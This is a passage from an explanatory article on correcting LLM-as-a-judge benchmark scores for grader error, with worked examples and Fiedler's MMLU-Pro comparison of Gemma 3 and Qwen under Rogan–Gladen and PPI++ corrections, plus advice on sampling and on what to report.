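The other methods rely on quantities that change with the model's accuracy. For example, 19% of the older model's rejected responses are correct, compared with 53% of the new model's. PPI++ could also reach 95%, but only with a weight of 1/J = 1.25 instead of the one that minimises variance. Fiedler proves that, with this weight, PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen are the same estimator. Any method that uses labels from one model to correct another's score has to divide by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small.

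Sharing the rates can do more harm than leaving the scores alone. Take the two models from the section on comparisons, which were both right 80% of the time but scored 79% and 73.4% because the grader's sensitivity was lower for model B. If the evaluator corrects both with the rates measured on model A, the scores become 80% and 73%. The correction fixes A's score but widens the false gap from 5.6 points to 7. In general, if the true rates for a model exceed the borrowed ones by Δs and Δt, and *J* is calculated from the borrowed rates, Fiedler's formula for the error in the corrected score is

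[a × Δs − (1 − a) × Δt] / J.

Error rates taken from other test sets can be just as misleading. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two models as judges to estimate what share of images in ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark, have wrong labels. For the half of the benchmark that doesn't come from ImageNet itself, the corrected estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which of four ImageNet image sets the judges' error rates came from. With error rates measured against human labels, the estimate was 48%.

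If the evaluator knows why the rates differ, correcting separately within groups can help. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the grader's rates for short and long responses, correcting each group and averaging the results. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of short correct responses and 85% of long correct ones, with a specificity of 0.85 for both, and that long responses make up 20% of the checked sample but 60% of a new model's responses. If the new model's true accuracy is 95%, a single correction would put its score about 6 points too low. Correcting each group separately would remove this error, provided length is the only reason the rates differ.

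### A confident result in the wrong direction

Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers, comparing two models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, had the difficult task of grading whether a model's reasoning led to the correct answer. They received the question and the reasoning, but not a reference answer or the option the model had chosen.

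A random third of the questions served as the checked sample, and the rest as the test. Fiedler compared the raw scores with four corrections:

- Rogan–Gladen with shared rates, measured only on Qwen's responses. This represents a developer who has labels for an existing model and none for its challenger.
- Rogan–Gladen with each model's own rates, which takes twice as many labels.
- PPI++ with each model's own labels on half of the checked questions, which costs the same as the shared version.
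- PPI++ with each model's own labels on all of the checked questions.

The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Math, Mistral Large | Math, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
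| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, half the questions | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, all the questions | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

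In biology, Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 4.8 points. It was more than 11 points behind in both judges' raw scores, and 22 or 33 points behind after the shared correction, depending on the judge, with intervals far from zero. When the correction uses the same rates for both models, it divides the raw difference between them by J. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's responses was 0.38, so its raw difference of −12.7 points became about −33.

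The division would have been harmless if the judge, Mistral Large, had accepted correct responses at the same rate for every model, but it accepted 99% of Qwen's and only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction therefore estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%. By Fiedler's formula, the difference in acceptance rates accounts for about 46 of those 52 points.

Measuring the rates separately fixed the overconfidence, but the resulting intervals were around 100 points wide. Mistral Large's J on Gemma 3's responses was 0.09, and dividing by a number so close to zero greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates.

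In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead by about 9 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. A likely reason is chance in which questions were checked. With judges this weak, PPI++ depends mostly on the labels, which covered at most about 240 biology questions, and Gemma 3 may have been lucky on those. PPI++ overestimated Gemma 3's score by about 4 points and underestimated Qwen's by about 5 or 6, and both errors widened the gap. Both judges were tested with the same split of the questions, so their similar results don't show that PPI++ would usually miss by this much.

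Fiedler recommends comparing J across models before sharing rates. In biology, J clearly differed between the models for both judges. The math results are more worrying because this check didn't reveal a problem. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 and 0.52 for Qwen, and with Gemma 4 as the judge, it was 0.64 and 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant, yet the shared correction turned a near-tie into a significant deficit for Gemma 3 with both judges.

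Comparing sensitivities would have helped with Mistral Large as the judge. It accepted 88.7% of Gemma 3's correct math responses and 94.7% of Qwen's, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. J is a noisier check because it also includes specificity, which the evaluator has to estimate from fewer responses when most are correct. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the sensitivities differed by 4.1 points and the interval just included zero, so no check of this kind would have been conclusive.

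Fiedler repeated the comparison on law and engineering questions, and PPI++ was again the most reliable method for comparing the models. All of its intervals for the difference contained the true value, though in law one interval for a single model's accuracy narrowly missed. The errors in Mistral Large's raw scores for law largely cancelled when the models were compared. Gemma 3 led by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6, even though the raw scores were 72% and 70% and the true accuracies were 33% and 31%.

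### Modelling the grader's biases

The corrections described so far use one sensitivity and one specificity for each model or group. An evaluator who suspects that the grader has several biases, such as favouring long responses and models from its own family, would need many groups, with only a few labels in each. *Skewed Score* (2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes fitting a regression instead.

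The regression predicts each grade from properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or a model, and of the response, *Skewed Score* explains, such as its length and which model wrote it. A simple version for yes-or-no verdicts might be

log-odds of acceptance = baseline for the model that wrote the response + leniency of the grader + effect of length + effect of a shared family.

If people and graders mark the same responses, the evaluator can also let the effect of length differ between them. If people accept long and short answers equally often but a grader accepts long ones more often, the difference estimates the grader's length bias. Suppose a grader from a different family than the model accepts 80% of its answers, and the estimated effect of a shared family is 0.5 in log-odds. A grader from the model's own family would then accept about 87% of the same answers, because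 the odds of acceptance rise from 4 to about 6.6.

The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. It can also be hierarchical, meaning that the estimate for each grader or question draws on the group average. This makes the estimates more stable when each grader or question has few labels, but it can hide an unusual grader. The framework's 2026 version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adds that an evaluator can predict what the grades would have been without an estimated bias, without running the grader again.

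Both versions demonstrate the method on simulated data, where the researchers know which biases exist. With real graders, the evaluator has to guess which properties matter, and the regression can't remove a bias it doesn't include. It also can't separate a bias from a real difference in quality without human grades or some other standard. The institute has released the models in an open-source package called HiBayes.

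### Drawing the sample

The safest sample is drawn at random from the responses that the score covers. If the evaluator is comparing models, people should label responses from each model, preferably to the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, so using the same questions removes much of the variation in difficulty from the difference between two scores.

Choosing only interesting cases, such as responses on which two graders disagree, makes the sample unrepresentative. An evaluator can label more of some kinds of response than others if they know how common each kind is and weight the results to match. The grader's verdict is a convenient way to divide the responses because it is known before anyone labels them. In the running example, the grader rejects 9% of responses. About half of these are correct, compared with over 99% of the accepted ones, so most of the uncertainty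 is in the rejected responses.

Suppose people label 71 responses that the grader rejected and 129 that it accepted. The evaluator multiplies the share correct in each group by the group's share of all 2,000 responses and adds the results. The margin falls to about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for PPI++ on a random sample. These 200 labels give the same precision as about 530 random ones. This exceeds the limit of twice the data because that limit applies only to labels drawn at random.

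This margin is approximate because people would find only about one wrong response among the 129 accepted ones. If they found none, up to about 2.3% of the accepted responses could still be wrong. The evaluator also has to reweight the four cells of the table before calculating sensitivity and specificity from such a sample.

The number of labels needed depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. With the example grader, PPI++ and 200 random labels, the margin of 2.5 points is enough to distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. Halving the margin would take about four times as many labels and four times as many graded responses. For a developer who wants to show a one-point improvement, it may be less work to fix the grader, for example by adding reference answers or allowing for unusual formats.

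### What to report

Fiedler's checklist starts with whether a score is raw or corrected and, if corrected, by which method. For the sample of 200, an evaluator could report:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 91.0% (1,820 of 2,000) |
| Human-checked sample | 200 further responses from the same model, drawn at random |
| Sensitivity | 95.8% (184 of 192) |
| Specificity | 87.5% (7 of 8) |
| Corrected score (PPI++) | 95.4%, with a 95% interval from 93.0% to 97.7% |
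| What the interval covers | chance in which questions were graded and which were checked |

The counts are as important as the percentages because a specificity based on eight responses is very uncertain, and J could plausibly be as low as 0.5. This uncertainty has little effect on the corrected score here, but a reader would need to know about it before reusing the rates for a weaker model. Evaluators who run a grader several times should also say whether the interval includes the variation between runs.

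When evaluators compare models, Fiedler also asks them to say whether the models share a checked sample, to justify sharing one if they do, and to give the difference in J with an interval. The math results are a good reason to give the differences in sensitivity and specificity as well. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the rates are equal, especially when the sample is small and the models are close.

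If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable result. On the biology questions, an evaluator using Mistral Large's verdicts could have reported anything from a 33-point deficit to a 15-point lead.
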